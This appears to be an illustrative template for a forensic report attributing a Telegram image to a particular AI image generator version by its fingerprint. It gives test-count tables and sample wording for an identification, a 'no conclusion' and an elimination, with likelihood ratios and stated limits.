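| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of source | One dated version of a model, not the website that ran it or the person who used it |
| Questioned picture | One file of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, downloaded from Telegram; earlier history unknown |
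| Candidates | Alder 2; three close relatives (Alder 1 and two fine-tunes of Alder 2); eight unrelated generators; five phone cameras |
| Reference samples | 200 images per source, all of stations, floods or crowds; generated at the same size in Alder 2's two public modes; all sent through Telegram |
| Method | Program version 3.1, with no departures from the written procedure; the laboratory set the thresholds before scoring the picture |
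| Tested conditions | New images of the same size and subjects, sent once through Telegram |
| Not tested | Screenshots, cropping, replacement decoders, other fine-tunes, and deliberate removal or imitation of a fingerprint |

The report would then give the test results for scores from 0 to 100:

| True source of the test image | 80 or more: identification | 20 to 79: no conclusion | Below 20: elimination |
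|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 480 | 108 | 12 |
| The three relatives | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| Unrelated generators and phones | 4 | 386 | 910 |

Only the finding would change with the score.

**If the picture scores 91:**

> The result supports the conclusion that Alder 2 made the picture. A score this high is about 40 times as probable if Alder 2 made the picture as if one of the three tested relatives did, and about 260 times as probable as if an unrelated source did. A relative that the laboratory did not test could also have made it. The laboratory has not estimated the probability that Alder 2 is the source, because that depends on the other evidence in the case. The result does not show who used the generator.

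**If the picture scores 54:**

> The finding is "no conclusion". The result neither links the picture to Alder 2 nor rules Alder 2 out, and it is not a "non-match". Scores in this range were about 2.7 times as common for images from the relatives, and about 1.7 times as common for images from the unrelated sources, as for images from Alder 2. This is weak evidence against Alder 2 and does not justify an elimination.

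**If the picture scores 9:**

> The result is an elimination. It supports the conclusion that Alder 2, in the two modes tested, did not make the picture. In tests on 600 images made by Alder 2, the program wrongly eliminated Alder 2 as the source of 12 (2%). Another generator or an altered copy of Alder 2 could have made the picture. The result does not show that the picture is a genuine photograph.

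The laboratory should also list the counts for each relative separately. If each relative supplied 200 test images and all 12 false identifications came from the same fine-tune, the first finding would be only about 13 times, not 40 times, as probable if the image came from Alder 2 as if it came from that fine-tune.
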